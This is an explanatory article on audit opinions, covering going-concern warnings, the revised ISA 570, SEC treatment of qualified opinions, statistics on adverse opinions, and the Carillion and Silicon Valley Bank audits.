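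An auditor's doubt could therefore shut a struggling company out of the public market just when it needed money, which must have made some auditors reluctant to express it. The SEC staff's current guidance, as reproduced by PwC, is milder. A company can file accounts with a going-concern report if it prominently discloses its difficulties and a viable plan to survive for twelve months from the date of the accounts. The plan can depend on the share sale itself, as long as the company discloses the minimum it needs to raise.

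In 1988 the AICPA, which then also wrote the standards for public-company audits, replaced the "subject to" qualification with a separate explanatory paragraph. The new standard applied to financial periods beginning in 1989 or later, and the PCAOB still uses it with some amendments.

The 1988 change made the warning milder in one respect, because the opinion itself became clean. But auditors, who could previously write "subject to" and leave readers to work out how worried they were, must now state that they have substantial doubt. A ban on conditional language also stops them from using the old wording in the new paragraph.

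### The revised international standard

The IAASB (2025) revised its going-concern standard, ISA 570, after corporate failures raised questions about auditors' responsibilities. *ISA 570 (Revised 2024), Going Concern* applies to financial periods beginning on or after December 15, 2026. For companies whose financial year is the calendar year, the first accounts affected are those for 2027, which most will publish in 2028. The UK's Financial Reporting Council has also published a final revision of its national version, according to the Center for Audit Quality (2026).

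*International Standard on Auditing 570 (Revised 2024), Going Concern*, available in full from the Malaysian Institute of Accountants (2025), calls the problem a "material uncertainty". This means that a threat is large and likely enough that the company may be unable to pay its debts and continue operating unless management's plans work. As in the US, the standard sets no percentage threshold.

Under the revised standard, the auditor must ask management to look at least twelve months beyond the date on which the company approves its accounts. The international accounting rule requires management to look only twelve months beyond the end of the financial year. In the US, by contrast, management has to look further ahead than the auditor. The auditor must also ask management about any threats it knows of beyond the period. If management refuses to extend its assessment and the auditor can't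 get enough evidence another way, this may be a scope limitation.

The bigger change is that auditors will have to address going concern even when they have no warning to give. An ordinary report must include a section headed "Going Concern", in which the auditor states that management was right to use the going-concern assumption, that the auditor has not identified a material uncertainty, and that none of this guarantees the company's survival. If a listed company's managers had to make significant judgments to conclude there was no material uncertainty, the auditor must also describe how it evaluated their assessment.

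For the bicycle maker, the results would be:

| The company's position | US public-company rules | Revised ISA 570 |
|---|---|---|
| No refinancing, doubt disclosed | Clean opinion with a going-concern paragraph | Clean opinion with a section headed "Material Uncertainty Related to Going Concern" |
| $30 million committed | Clean opinion, with no need to mention going concern | Clean opinion with a "Going Concern" section reporting no material uncertainty |
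| No refinancing, doubt not disclosed | Qualified or adverse opinion | Qualified or adverse opinion, with a "Material Uncertainty Related to Going Concern" section |

If the company has no realistic alternative to closing but management still uses the going-concern assumption, the revised standard requires an adverse opinion.

In the second row, a US auditor can leave going concern out of the report, while an auditor using the revised international standard has to sign a statement that it found no material uncertainty. Investors may well learn to skip this statement, because nearly every healthy company's report will contain the same sentences. It could still be useful if having to sign it makes auditors think harder about doubtful cases.

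The PCAOB has not yet revised AS 2415. The PCAOB said its staff were developing a proposal in late 2025, partly because investors had raised concerns about how well auditors' going-concern reporting worked. In May, Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Sets Fresh Priorities, Scraps Biden-Era Projects* (2026) reported that the board's new leaders had dropped almost all of its pending projects. By late November, after a public consultation, going concern was back on the agenda in the PCAOB's *Standard-Setting, Research, Rulemaking, and Related Activities*. The board was considering whether to coordinate the auditor's duties better with management's and whether to move closer to the revised ISA 570, and its staff were still drawing up a project plan.

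## How often do auditors issue each kind of negative opinion?

Going-concern warnings are common among US public companies, while every other kind of negative opinion on their accounts is very rare. Auditors added a going-concern paragraph to 19.6 percent of more than 6,700 annual reports for fiscal 2025, according to Ideagen's *Going concern opinions*. Ideagen is a software company that produces Audit Analytics, a database of audit opinions that companies file with the SEC.

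Percentages for the other opinions are hard to find, probably because auditors issue so few of them. Audit Analytics' *Disclaimer of opinion*, a post about a small Arizona company whose records were too poor to audit, describes disclaimers as "very, very rare" since the reforms of 2002 and qualified opinions as equally rare. Companies filed about 7,500 annual reports for fiscal 2022, so even ten such opinions in a year would be one report in 750.

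### The SEC's refusal of qualified accounts

US public companies must file audited accounts, and the SEC's staff don't count accounts with a qualified opinion as audited. Their position, in Topic 1.E.2 of the SEC's *Codification of Staff Accounting Bulletins*, covers both reasons for qualifying an opinion. If evidence was missing, the auditor couldn't do all the work that professional standards require, so in the staff's view the required audit hasn't taken place. If the auditor objects to the accounting, the staff presume that the accounts are inaccurate or misleading, even if the notes or the auditor's report include an explanation.

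Under the SEC staff's manual, an annual report with a qualified opinion, an adverse opinion or a disclaimer is deficient and counts as late, so the company can lose the use of shorter forms for selling new shares and for issuing shares to employees. The staff may waive an objection to a qualified opinion in rare cases, but the company has to ask before it files. Lenders may also react. When the drug maker Valeant filed late in 2016, anything other than a clean opinion could have put it in default on substantial loans, according to Audit Analytics.

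The SEC rejects both qualified and adverse opinions, so a listed company needs a clean one. It therefore gains little from persuading its auditor to issue a qualified opinion instead of an adverse one.

If the garden-tool company from the earlier example is listed, refusing to correct its $1.2 million inventory overstatement would make the whole annual report deficient. This gives the auditor a lot of leverage, and a sensible management corrects the figure and gets a clean opinion. But the company also gets a clean opinion if the auditor won't use that leverage and accepts a weak argument that the lawnmowers are worth what the company claims. Investors get the same report in both cases, so they can't tell from the rarity of qualified opinions whether auditors usually win or lose these arguments.

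### Where the disagreements go

Many disputes presumably end with the company correcting its accounts, so the auditor's opinion doesn't mention them. A company that needs more time can notify the SEC and get 15 extra days to file its annual report. It has little reason to file on time with a qualified opinion, since that report would count as late anyway.

The auditor may also resign, decline to stand for another year, or be dismissed by the company. The company then has four business days to file a Form 8-K, which announces important events between regular reports, according to the law firm Perkins Coie.

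When a company and its auditor part ways, the company must explain how. The law firm Cooley's *Auditor Changes and Disagreements Disclosure* advises clients to write that the auditor resigned, was dismissed or declined to stand for re-election. The company must also state whether there were any disagreements, even if there were none. It sends this account to the departing auditor, asks for a letter stating whether the auditor agrees, and files the letter with its disclosure form. It must then repeat the disclosure for at least two years in the documents it sends shareholders before their annual meeting.

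The form must also mention certain past opinions. SEC staff answers reprinted in PwC's *Section 111. Item 304* confirm that these include a going-concern paragraph from either of the last two years, so a company can't hide the warning by replacing the firm that gave it. The company may also have to report that its former auditor had decided the audit needed to be much more extensive.

The auditor's letter is the closest thing in the US system to a published statement of dissent by an auditor who never issued a negative opinion. But a letter is filed only when the auditor leaves. If the auditor stays, the company files nothing, whether the auditor gave way or won the argument, so these filings can't provide the missing count of disagreements.

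### Who gets going-concern opinions?

The overall rate was 19.6 percent, but it varied greatly by company size. For fiscal 2025, only 0.3 percent of "large accelerated filers" (roughly, companies with at least $700 million of shares in public hands) received a going-concern opinion, compared with 36 percent of companies in the smallest group. Ideagen also found that over 70 percent of the year's going-concern opinions were repeats from the year before, so fewer than 6 percent of all annual reports contained a new one.

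Much of this difference arises because small companies are more likely to run out of money, not because their auditors are more willing to issue warnings. A biotechnology start-up with no sales and eight months' cash should get a going-concern warning, while a large company can usually borrow or sell assets. The figures don't show whether auditors apply the same standard to large and small companies.

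Audit Analytics' *Going Concerns* (2023) reports that going-concern opinions peaked at 2,853, or 28.3 percent of companies, in fiscal 2008, during the financial crisis. The rate fell to 18.5 percent in fiscal 2020, the first year of the pandemic, and rose to 21.6 percent in fiscal 2021 and 24.3 percent in fiscal 2022.

Special purpose acquisition companies (SPACs) contributed a lot to this. A SPAC is a listed shell that raises money from investors, looks for a private company to buy, and must normally return the money if it doesn't find one by a deadline. When the deadline falls within a year, the auditor has reason to doubt that the shell will survive, though investors may lose very little if it closes. For fiscal 2022, 540 of the 572 SPACs and similar shells in the database received a going-concern opinion, making up 30 percent of all such opinions. Without these shells, the overall rate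 would have been about 18.5 percent instead of 24.3 percent.

SPACs account for most of the increase in 2021, when a boom brought hundreds of them to the market. In 2022, the number of SPACs with a warning fell by 2 percent while the total for all companies rose by 102, so operating companies must have received more warnings. Drug developers were among them, since 40 percent of the going-concern opinions in that sector were new.

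The number of going-concern opinions fell again in 2023, to 1,515, according to *Number of Going Concern Opinions Decreased by 31% Since 2004*, published by the New York State Society of CPAs. The total can fall without companies getting healthier, because those that stop filing drop out of the count. Audit Analytics found that, of the companies with a going-concern opinion for fiscal 2021, 107 had a clean report without the warning a year later and 484 filed no annual report. Some of the 484 had presumably failed, but companies also stop filing when they are bought or, like many SPACs, return investors' money.

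### Adverse opinions on internal control

After Enron, Congress required auditors of larger US public companies to also give an opinion on internal control over financial reporting, and these opinions are adverse fairly often. Internal controls are the company's own checks against errors and fraud, such as a rule that the person who approves a payment can't also record it.

The auditor must give an adverse opinion if it finds even one material weakness, meaning a control failure that leaves a reasonable possibility of an undetected material misstatement. Under the SEC manual, it can't write that controls were effective "except for" one weakness, or that they were "adequate" or "sufficiently effective". The auditor must disclaim an opinion if a restriction kept it from doing its work, and the SEC expects this to be rare.

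An adverse control opinion doesn't invalidate the annual report. The manual treats a filing as deficient if a required control report is missing, but not if the report finds the controls ineffective. The auditor only has to consider whether the weakness affected its opinion on the accounts, and tell readers whether it did.

Audit Analytics' *SOX 404 Disclosures* (2023) gives the number of companies whose auditors issued an adverse control opinion, and their share of all the companies that received a control opinion:

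| Fiscal year | Adverse opinions | Share | Fiscal year | Adverse opinions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 450 | 15.8% | 2014 | 236 | 6.0% |
| 2005 | 489 | 12.5% | 2015 | 237 | 6.2% |
| 2006 | 414 | 9.7% | 2016 | 246 | 6.7% |
| 2007 | 361 | 8.0% | 2017 | 190 | 5.3% |
| 2008 | 266 | 5.9% | 2018 | 243 | 6.7% |
| 2009 | 169 | 4.0% | 2019 | 247 | 6.8% |
| 2010 | 141 | 3.5% | 2020 | 152 | 4.7% |
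| 2011 | 174 | 4.3% | 2021 | 213 | 6.2% |
| 2012 | 165 | 4.2% | 2022 | 257 | 7.6% |
| 2013 | 187 | 4.8% | | | |

The early fall could mean that companies repaired their controls once auditors had to check them. In fiscal 2022, 28 percent of companies getting their first control opinion got an adverse one, against 7.6 percent overall, which fits this explanation. The table alone can't rule out that auditors also became more lenient.

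For later years, the accounting firm KPMG counted companies that disclosed a material weakness, which is nearly the same measure. In KPMG's *Trends in material weaknesses* (2026), the share rose from 4 percent in its 2021 study year to 9 percent in 2024, then fell to 7 percent in 2025, or 238 of 3,307 annual reports. Most of the 740 companies that disclosed a weakness between 2021 and 2025 did so in only one of those years, while 269 did so more than once.

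Smaller companies don't need an auditor's opinion on their controls, but their managers still have to assess those controls. In fiscal 2022, 39.9 percent of these managers reported that the controls were ineffective. The usual problems were too few trained accountants and too few people to divide the work among. For fiscal 2025, Ideagen's *SOX 404 disclosures* gives an adverse rate of 37.3 percent for the smallest group of companies and 3.8 percent for the largest. About three-quarters of that year's adverse management reports were repeats, so many companies seem able to operate for years despite them.

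The exemption for small companies lowers the rates in the table and saves those companies money. The GAO, which audits the federal government for Congress, found that audit fees rose by a median of $219,000, or 13 percent, in the year a company lost the exemption.

### Does the SEC's refusal explain the gap?

Auditors gave 257 adverse opinions on internal control for fiscal 2022 and hardly any on accounts. I think part of the gap exists because auditors are more willing to criticize a paying client when the SEC will still accept the filing. But the two opinions also judge different things, so the gap would be large even if the SEC accepted every qualified opinion.

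A control opinion describes the company's controls at the end of its financial year, while the accounts can change until the auditor signs. Suppose the tool company's auditor discovers the $1.2 million inventory error in February, and the company's own controls would have missed it. The company corrects the error and gets a clean opinion on its accounts, but it can't change the controls it had in December. The SEC manual lists this kind of discovery as an indicator of a material weakness, so the same audit may well produce an adverse control opinion. Some disputes that are settled before the auditor signs the opinion on the accounts probably still show up in the control opinion.

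The threshold for a negative opinion is also lower for a company's controls than for its accounts. The auditor can issue one on the controls if there is a reasonable possibility that they would miss a material misstatement, even if every figure is right, whereas a negative opinion on the accounts requires an actual material misstatement that the company won't correct.

An auditor can issue an adverse opinion on a company's internal controls while agreeing with management. Management must assess the controls first, and it can't call them effective if it knows of a material weakness. If management has admitted the weakness, the adverse opinion confirms what the company has already disclosed. The auditor has to contradict management in print only when management leaves out a weakness or describes it unfairly. The yearly totals include both situations, so they overstate how often auditors publicly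 disagree with management.

Going-concern opinions provide a better test, because auditors can report the same problem in two forms. The SEC rejects an opinion that is qualified over going-concern problems but accepts a clean opinion with an added warning, and auditors issue well over a thousand clean opinions with that warning a year. Companies often include one when they register shares for sale. Audit Analytics found going-concern opinions in 55.9 percent of the 456 registration statements in its fiscal 2022 data, more than twice the rate in annual reports.

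This isn't a clean test either, because the auditing standard normally calls for the added paragraph anyway. The SEC's refusal probably reduces qualified opinions mainly by making companies fix the problems that would cause them. It's unclear how many more it prevents by making auditors reluctant to issue them.

Since 2007, auditors have used "adverse", their harshest word, in between 3.5 and 8 percent of control opinions each year. This counts against the explanation that they avoid harsh words. The consequences for the client seem to matter more than the wording.

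### How often did companies that restated have a warning?

A high rate of negative opinions is useful only if they go to the right companies. Restatements, in which a company corrects accounts it has already published, allow a partial check on this.

Rice and Weber (2011), in *How Effective is Internal Control Reporting under SOX 404?*, studied companies that restated their accounts because of errors traceable to weak controls. Every company therefore had a weakness when it published the wrong figures, but only 32.4 percent disclosed one in their control reports at the time. The rest reported effective controls, and their auditors agreed. The share that disclosed a weakness fell over the period.

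Some of these weaknesses must have been easier to see afterwards than at the time. But Rice and Weber also found that incentives mattered. Companies were less likely to disclose an existing weakness if they needed to raise money, were larger, paid their auditor more for non-audit services, or used one of the biggest audit firms. They were more likely to disclose one if their auditor put in more effort, or if they had a new auditor or new managers.

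Rice and Weber note that their result for the biggest firms may be biased. If a good auditor catches most errors before publication, only its failures lead to restatements, so a sample of restatements will make it look worse than it is. Their sample also excludes companies with weak controls whose accounts happened to be right, so the 32.4 percent can't be applied to all companies with weaknesses.

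In a later study with Biyu Wu, they looked at 659 companies that restated between November 2004 and the end of 2010. Only 134, or about 20 percent, had reported a material weakness before announcing the restatement, according to Global Compliance News' *Study disclosing internal control weaknesses may backfire* (2015). This figure is lower partly because the sample wasn't limited to companies whose errors had been traced to weak controls.

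The later study also points to a perverse incentive. Once the accounts proved wrong, managers could plausibly claim not to have known about a weakness only if they hadn't disclosed it. Disclosing a weakness can therefore leave a company worse off after a restatement than staying silent, which gives managers a reason to argue with an auditor who wants to report one.

### Qualified opinions in Europe and China

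Outside the US, listed companies do publish the opinions that the SEC refuses. McKeon's (2021) *Audit Opinion Types Available in Our Europe Database* gives an example of each of the three kinds, all issued by large private firms auditing listed companies.

- The Swiss food company Hochdorf received a qualified opinion from EY for 2019 because it was uncertain whether the company would recover certain loans. EY also added a going-concern warning.
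- The British retailer Mothercare received a disclaimer from Grant Thornton for the year to March 2020, a few days into the first pandemic lockdown. Grant Thornton lacked evidence about its inventory and its retail operations, and doubted that it would survive.
- LumX, a financial group listed in Switzerland, received an adverse opinion from BDO for 2019. BDO concluded that goodwill, the premium LumX had paid for businesses it had bought, was overstated by $21.1 million. LumX left the exchange the following June.

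McKeon attributes the difference between Hochdorf and LumX to Hochdorf having a single issue and LumX having misstatements throughout its accounts. But BDO's objection also concerned a single asset. The overstatement was pervasive presumably because it was so large relative to the rest of the accounts, which is enough under the international definition. McKeon describes adverse opinions as the rarest kind in Europe too, where most opinions are clean.

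In recent years, auditors in China have given very roughly one listed company in twenty something other than a standard clean report. This includes clean opinions with a going-concern or other warning paragraph, so the share with a qualified opinion or a disclaimer is smaller, and adverse opinions are almost unknown. A qualified opinion doesn't by itself invalidate a Chinese company's annual report. An adverse opinion or a disclaimer puts the company on a public delisting watch, and it can lose its listing if the next year's opinion isn't good enough. Auditors issue qualified opinions much more often in China than in the US. This is consistent with auditors issuing more of them where regulators accept them, though weaker accounts or different enforcement could also explain the difference.

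### Negative opinions on public bodies

Some public bodies receive a negative opinion year after year. The European Court of Auditors, which audits the EU's budget, gave an adverse opinion on EU spending every year from 2019 to 2024, but a clean opinion on the EU's accounts in all of those years. The adverse opinion concerns whether payments followed the rules, for example whether a farmer or a research institute was entitled to the money claimed. The court estimated that 3.6 percent of the 2024 spending broke the rules, above the 2 percent it treats as material. A company's auditor doesn't give an opinion on anything like this, so the EU figure is more comparable to the control opinions than to the opinions on companies' accounts.

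The US Defense Department has received a disclaimer every year since its first full audit, for fiscal 2018. It still can't produce reliable records for much of its property and equipment. Some parts of the department, such as the Marine Corps, have obtained clean opinions.

English councils received hundreds of disclaimers from late 2024 onward because their auditors had fallen years behind and the government set deadlines to clear the backlog. Auditors who couldn't finish in time had to disclaim an opinion. A council with good records could therefore get the same opinion as one with none, which seriously weakens a disclaimer as a warning.

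The way each auditor is chosen and paid also differs:

| Whose accounts or spending | Who chooses the auditor | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| US listed companies | The company's audit committee | The company |
| European and Chinese listed companies | The company, usually by a shareholder vote | The company |
| The European Union | The member states' governments appoint the court's members after consulting the European Parliament | The EU budget |
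| US Defense Department | By law, its inspector general, who hires private firms for much of the work | The government, largely from defense funds |
| English councils | For most, a separate national appointments body | The council, at fees the appointments body sets |

The audited bodies in the last three rows can't easily replace their auditors, and all three have received repeated negative opinions. This fits the theory that auditors who can't be dismissed are more willing to issue negative opinions, but the evidence is weak. The Defense Department would be hard to audit whoever paid the auditor. It also keeps its funding after a disclaimer, whereas a listed company may lose access to the stock market. A rate for thousands of companies isn't comparable with one department's record, and the table includes the three public bodies because their negative opinions are well known.

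The European and Chinese companies are a better comparison for American ones because they also choose and pay their auditors. Yet some of their auditors have issued qualified opinions, adverse opinions and disclaimers, so payment by the client can't be the whole reason such opinions have almost disappeared from US companies' accounts.

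## Do going-concern opinions come before companies fail?

About nine in ten US companies that receive a going-concern opinion don't file for bankruptcy within the next year. Among US companies that do file, whether or not they received an opinion, only about half had this warning in their last audit report. Researchers call it a type I error when a company gets a warning but survives, and a type II error when a company fails without a warning.

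*There's No Place Like Home*, a study of what makes these opinions accurate, cites research from 1990 and 1995 in which only 10 percent of warned companies filed for bankruptcy within a year. In the US studies that Carson and co-authors reviewed in 2013, roughly 80 to 90 percent of warned companies survived the following year, and roughly 40 to 50 percent of bankrupt companies had received no warning. Most of the fiscal 2025 warnings were repeats, which also suggests that most warned companies survive for a while, because a company can only get a second warning if it is still filing accounts a year after the first.

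The table shows how the two rates fit together for 1,000 hypothetical companies, of which 100 receive a warning and 20 go bankrupt within a year. It uses the 10 percent failure rate among warned companies and assumes that half of the bankrupt companies had a warning.

| | Bankrupt within a year | Not bankrupt | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 10 | 90 | 100 |
| No warning | 10 | 890 | 900 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

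Of the 100 companies with a warning, 10 percent fail, and these 10 companies are half of the 20 that fail overall. Only 1.1 percent of companies without a warning fail, so a company with a warning is about nine times as likely to fail.

The auditors in this table judge 900 of the 1,000 companies correctly. An auditor who never gave a going-concern warning would judge 980 correctly but would be useless to investors. Because failure is so rare, the overall share of correct reports is a poor measure of an auditor's skill.

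### Why a survivor doesn't prove the warning wrong

A warning expresses substantial doubt, and auditing standards have never required auditors to predict bankruptcies. Geiger, Gold and Wallage (2021) reviewed 172 papers in *Auditing Going Concern Uncertainty*. They use the terms "type I error" and "type II error" because other researchers do, but note that neither is really an error by the auditor.

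Suppose auditors could measure risk exactly, and each of the 100 warned companies had a 10 percent chance of failing. About 90 would probably survive, even though the auditors had described the risk correctly in every case. A reader could still object that a 10 percent risk is too low to call "substantial doubt". The standards give no percentage, so the survival rate can't settle that argument.

Bankruptcy is also a narrower event than the one auditors warn about. Under the PCAOB's standard, auditors consider whether the company can pay its debts as they fall due without selling much of its business, restructuring its debts or taking similar steps. If the electric-bicycle maker from the earlier example persuades its bank in July to swap the $20 million loan for most of its shares, it avoids bankruptcy, but its old shareholders lose nearly everything. A study that counts only bankruptcies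 would record the warning as a false alarm.

Either kind of error can hurt an auditor. According to Geiger and colleagues, a failure without a warning often brings the auditor substantial costs from lawsuits and lost reputation, while a company that survives a warning is significantly more likely to change auditors. Missing a failure costs the auditor more, but losing a client is more likely because most warned companies survive.

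Auditors could catch more failures by warning more companies, but this would normally produce more false alarms too. In Australia, auditors became more likely to issue warnings after several large companies collapsed in 2001. *Auditors' going-concern-modified opinions after 2001* (Carey, Kortum and Moroney, 2012) compared the periods before and after the collapses and found that about the same share of companies survived a first warning. If auditors had simply become more nervous, that share should have risen. Auditors may have previously left out warnings they should have given, or the companies may have been weaker in the later period.

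### Auditors and statistical models

A bankruptcy model estimates a company's chance of failing from data on past companies. It typically combines figures such as debts, profits and cash with movements in the share price. Auditors see all of this, and also read the board's minutes and ask about loan negotiations, so they ought to predict failure better than the model does.

In a 2020 study of US companies, Gutierrez, Krupa, Minutti-Meza and Vulcheva found that going-concern opinions alone predicted defaults about as well as a statistical model. Adding the opinions to the model improved its predictions somewhat, so auditors seem to know something that isn't in the companies' public figures.

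These comparisons depend on where the researcher sets the model's threshold. A model that flags every company with at least a 1 percent risk of failure will catch nearly all the failures, along with hundreds of companies that survive. A fair comparison counts how many failures each method catches with the same number of warnings. Even then, an auditor has to defend its warning to a client that may fire the auditor, which might explain some of auditors' disappointing performance. The evidence on fees, covered later, addresses that possibility more directly.

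### How many UK failures came without a warning?

Auditors look considerably worse in a widely reported British study than in the US studies. *Reward for failure*, by Brackley, Jabbour and colleagues, covers the 250 largest publicly traded companies that entered liquidation between 2010 and 2022. Only about a quarter had received a going-concern warning or a negative opinion in their last audited accounts. The rate was 38 percent for KPMG's clients, 36 percent for Deloitte's, 23 percent for PwC's, 20 percent for EY's and 17 percent for clients of smaller firms. Brackley and colleagues caution against ranking the firms on these figures, since KPMG and Deloitte audited weaker companies.

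The headline figure may be misleading, because shareholders in Britain can liquidate a solvent company, for example because they have sold its business and want the money. An auditor would have no reason to warn about that company's debts. In describing their method, the researchers don't say whether they excluded such cases, and only 40 percent of the companies had reported a loss in their last accounts.

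The warning rate among companies in obvious trouble is a safer figure. Of the 250 companies, 39 had both made a loss and owed more than they owned. Auditors had warned about 20 of these, or 51 percent, which is close to the US rate, compared with only roughly one in five of the rest. The lack of a warning for the other 19 is harder to excuse than the headline figure, although a company that owes more than it owns can keep trading if its lenders or parent company keep supporting it.

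The ICAEW, a professional body for accountants in England and Wales, complained that the research neglected directors' role in company failures and the government's decision to halt audit reforms. Neither complaint explains why so many auditors gave no warning.

### What happens to a company after a warning?

Investors usually sell when a company discloses a going-concern report. In *Investor Reaction to Going Concern Audit Reports*, Menon and Williams (2010) used a much larger sample than earlier studies and found negative excess returns at disclosure, meaning that the shares did worse than market movements would explain. The reaction was stronger if the auditor mentioned trouble in obtaining finance, or if the warning put the company in breach of a loan agreement.

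Part of the fall in share price after a going-concern warning may be a reaction to the company's annual results, which are often very poor and which most companies publish at the same time as the warning. *Measuring the market response to going concern modifications* found that share prices fell significantly further when the warning came with the results than when it came afterwards. Studies that measure only the total fall may therefore overstate the effect of the warning.

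Kausar, Taffler and Tan (2009), in *The Going-Concern Market Anomaly*, found that investors also react too slowly to going-concern warnings. After first-time warnings in the US from 1993 to 2005, the shares fell by another 14 percent over the following year. But the market responded fully at once when an auditor withdrew a warning. Small investors may be part of the reason, since some seem to buy these shares as they would a lottery ticket. Prices fell by only 3.6 percent on the announcement where small investors were net buyers, compared with at least 9 percent where they were net sellers.

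Lenders can react more forcefully than shareholders. Some loan agreements require an audit report without a going-concern warning, so a warning can put the borrower in default. The lender may then demand early repayment, or agree to wait in return for a higher interest rate or more collateral. Suppliers who read the report may ask for cash in advance. These demands leave a company that is already short of cash with even less.

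### Do warnings cause the failures they announce?

Managers often argue that a warning will cause the failure it predicts, and they are sometimes right. If the bicycle maker has a 30 percent chance of failing, and a warning makes its suppliers stop giving credit, the chance might rise to 40 percent. An auditor who believes this may hesitate to give the warning.

The effect of a warning on a company's chance of failing is hard to measure. Warned companies fail more often than others, but they were in worse shape to begin with. Researchers usually compare warned companies with unwarned ones that have similar losses, debts and cash. If the warned companies still fail more often, the warnings may have contributed. But auditors may have warned them because of something the researchers can't see, such as a bank's letter refusing a new loan, and those companies would have been more likely to fail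 even without a warning.

A better approach is to compare the clients of strict and lenient auditors, because two similar companies may get different reports depending on who audits them. If the strict auditors' clients fail more often, the warnings probably caused some of the failures. This inference holds only if strict auditors don't attract riskier clients, and nobody can be sure of that because companies choose their auditors.

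Studies conflict on whether a going-concern opinion itself makes bankruptcy more likely. Vanstraelen reported in 2003 that it did among Belgian companies, while Citron and Taffler found no evidence of this in a 2001 study of British companies. Both could be right, since the effect should depend on how heavily companies rely on short-term credit and how quickly their lenders can withdraw it.

Even if a warning causes some failures, that isn't a good reason to leave it out. The suppliers who would have demanded cash after seeing it are among the people who rely on the accounts, and withholding the warning moves the company's risk onto them.

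### Carillion

Carillion, a British construction and services company, went into liquidation in January 2018. KPMG had given it clean opinions for 2014, 2015 and 2016, according to *Sanctions against KPMG LLP, KPMG Audit plc and two former partners* (2023) by the Financial Reporting Council, the UK's audit regulator. In 2017 Carillion announced expected provisions of about £1.5 billion, mainly for losses on its contracts, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *KPMG U.K. Fined a Record £21 Million Over Carillion Audit Scandal* (2023).

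Builders recognize profit on a long contract before they finish it, so their accounts depend on estimates of what the remaining work will cost. An optimistic estimate can hide a loss for years. KPMG knew of this danger when it audited Carillion. The FRC's *Summary of Findings in Decision 1* reports failings in KPMG's work on eight of Carillion's most significant UK contracts. Many of the failings across the three audits were in areas already identified as posing a significant risk of misstatement.

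Auditing standards required KPMG to gather enough evidence and to treat management's explanations with professional scepticism. The FRC found that it did neither properly. KPMG also failed to respond to signs that Carillion's core operations were losing money and that "short-term and unsustainable measures" were supporting its cash flow, according to *KPMG fined record £21m for Carillion audit failures*. Such signs should make an auditor question whether a company can survive.

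The audit records were also unreliable. Insurance Journal (2023) reported that Peter Meehan, the partner in charge, sometimes told his team to record that he had reviewed working papers when he hadn't. The team finished some procedures more than six weeks after KPMG signed its report. In a separate case, a disciplinary tribunal found misconduct over false and misleading information that the FRC received when it inspected the 2016 audit.

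The FRC fined KPMG £30 million for its Carillion audits but reduced the fine to £21 million because the firm cooperated and admitted its failures. KPMG's UK chief executive, Jon Holt, said he "simply cannot defend the work that we did on Carillion" (Construction Enquirer, *KPMG hit with record £21m fine over Carillion audit failures*, 2023).

A competent audit might still have ended without a going-concern warning, because KPMG could have made Carillion recognize its losses earlier and then concluded that the company's banks would support it. But KPMG hadn't done the work needed to know. Ministers promised audit reforms after the collapse, but the government dropped them in January 2026 as too expensive for companies, according to Bloomberg Law's *UK Groups Warn Axing Audit Reform Risks More Corporate Collapses* (2026).

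### Silicon Valley Bank

KPMG also audited Silicon Valley Bank, and in this case it knew most of the important facts. It signed a clean opinion with no going-concern warning on February 24, 2023, and the bank collapsed 14 days later. The fullest account of the audit is *This Industry Is a Joke* (2025), a report by the Democratic staff of the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations.

The bank had put $91.3 billion, or 43 percent of its assets, into bonds that it planned to hold until they were repaid. Accounting rules let a bank show such bonds at roughly what it paid for them. When interest rates rose, the bonds' market value fell to $76.2 billion, a loss of $15.1 billion that the bank disclosed but didn't deduct from its profit. If the bank sold any of these bonds, it would have to stop valuing the rest at cost.

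KPMG had tested these figures. The day before signing, it completed a checklist of 64 events or conditions that might threaten the bank's survival, and answered "no" to all of them. The subcommittee's staff thought at least six answers should have been "yes". One question was whether the share price had fallen more than 20 percent in the past year, and it had fallen about 66 percent in 2022. Another was about regulatory inquiries, and the Federal Reserve had told the bank that it intended to take enforcement action. KPMG also knew about the slump in venture capital, on which many of the bank's customers relied.

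By answering "no" throughout, KPMG avoided having to write down why the condition didn't raise substantial doubt. A "yes" would have required that explanation, but not a warning.

Jack Pohlman, KPMG's lead partner on the audit, admitted that the answer about the share price was a "documentation error" but defended the other five. He argued that the bonds were safe, government-backed securities that produced about $13 billion in cash a year, and that the $15 billion loss would disappear as the bonds were repaid. KPMG added that regulators had considered the bank unlikely to fail and that stock analysts expected its troubles to pass. In 2023 the firm said it stood by its audits, according to Bloomberg Tax's *KPMG Pledges Cooperation in Senate Probe of Bank Audits*.

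Pohlman was right about the bonds, but the bank could wait for repayment only if its depositors didn't withdraw their money. Many depositors were start-ups running short of new funding, and an executive had told the board in October 2022 that deposit growth was slowing. KPMG's own papers described the bank's customers as concentrated in industries vulnerable to a downturn. The papers therefore covered both the bonds and the risk to deposits, and an auditor who considered them together would at least have had to ask what would happen if depositors withdrew their money faster than the bonds matured.

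Depositors tried to withdraw over $140 billion within 48 hours, and it is hard to blame an auditor for not predicting such a fast run. A going-concern warning on February 24 might also have set off the run two weeks earlier, because depositors with more money in the bank than the government insures have good reason to leave at the first hint of trouble. The risk that a warning will cause the failure it predicts is much more serious for a bank than for a manufacturer.

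The subcommittee's staff took no position on whether KPMG had broken auditing standards, and could not say whether a more thorough review would have changed anything. Investors sued, and in August 2026 a federal judge let them add a claim that KPMG had ignored red flags (Varona, 2026, *KPMG Must Face Beefed Up Investor Suit Over SVB Failure*). Three months later KPMG agreed to pay $224.5 million to settle the case (Corso, 2026, *KPMG To Pay $224M To Get Out Of SVB Investor Suit*), so a trial is unlikely to decide whether those red flags should have led to a warning.

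## Does payment by the client make negative opinions rarer?

Auditors don't seem to give milder opinions to clients that pay higher fees, but they do lose business after criticizing a client. In a large experiment with environmental auditors in India, auditors reported far more honestly once the audited factories could no longer choose or pay them. These findings are consistent with clients influencing auditors mainly through the power to replace them, which clients that pay modest fees also have.

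### Do higher fees buy milder opinions?

US companies have had to disclose what they pay their auditors since early 2001, and researchers soon began comparing those fees with the auditors' opinions. DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002), in *Do Non–Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?*, found no significant link between a company's chance of receiving a going-concern opinion and its non-audit fees, audit fees or total fees. The result held when they allowed for unexpected fees, the part of a fee that a company's size and other features don't explain.

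DeFond and colleagues thought that auditors' fear of lawsuits and lost reputation outweighed the attraction of the fee. That can't be the whole explanation, because researchers also found no sign of fee-related leniency among private companies in Norway, where auditors have much less to fear from lawsuits.

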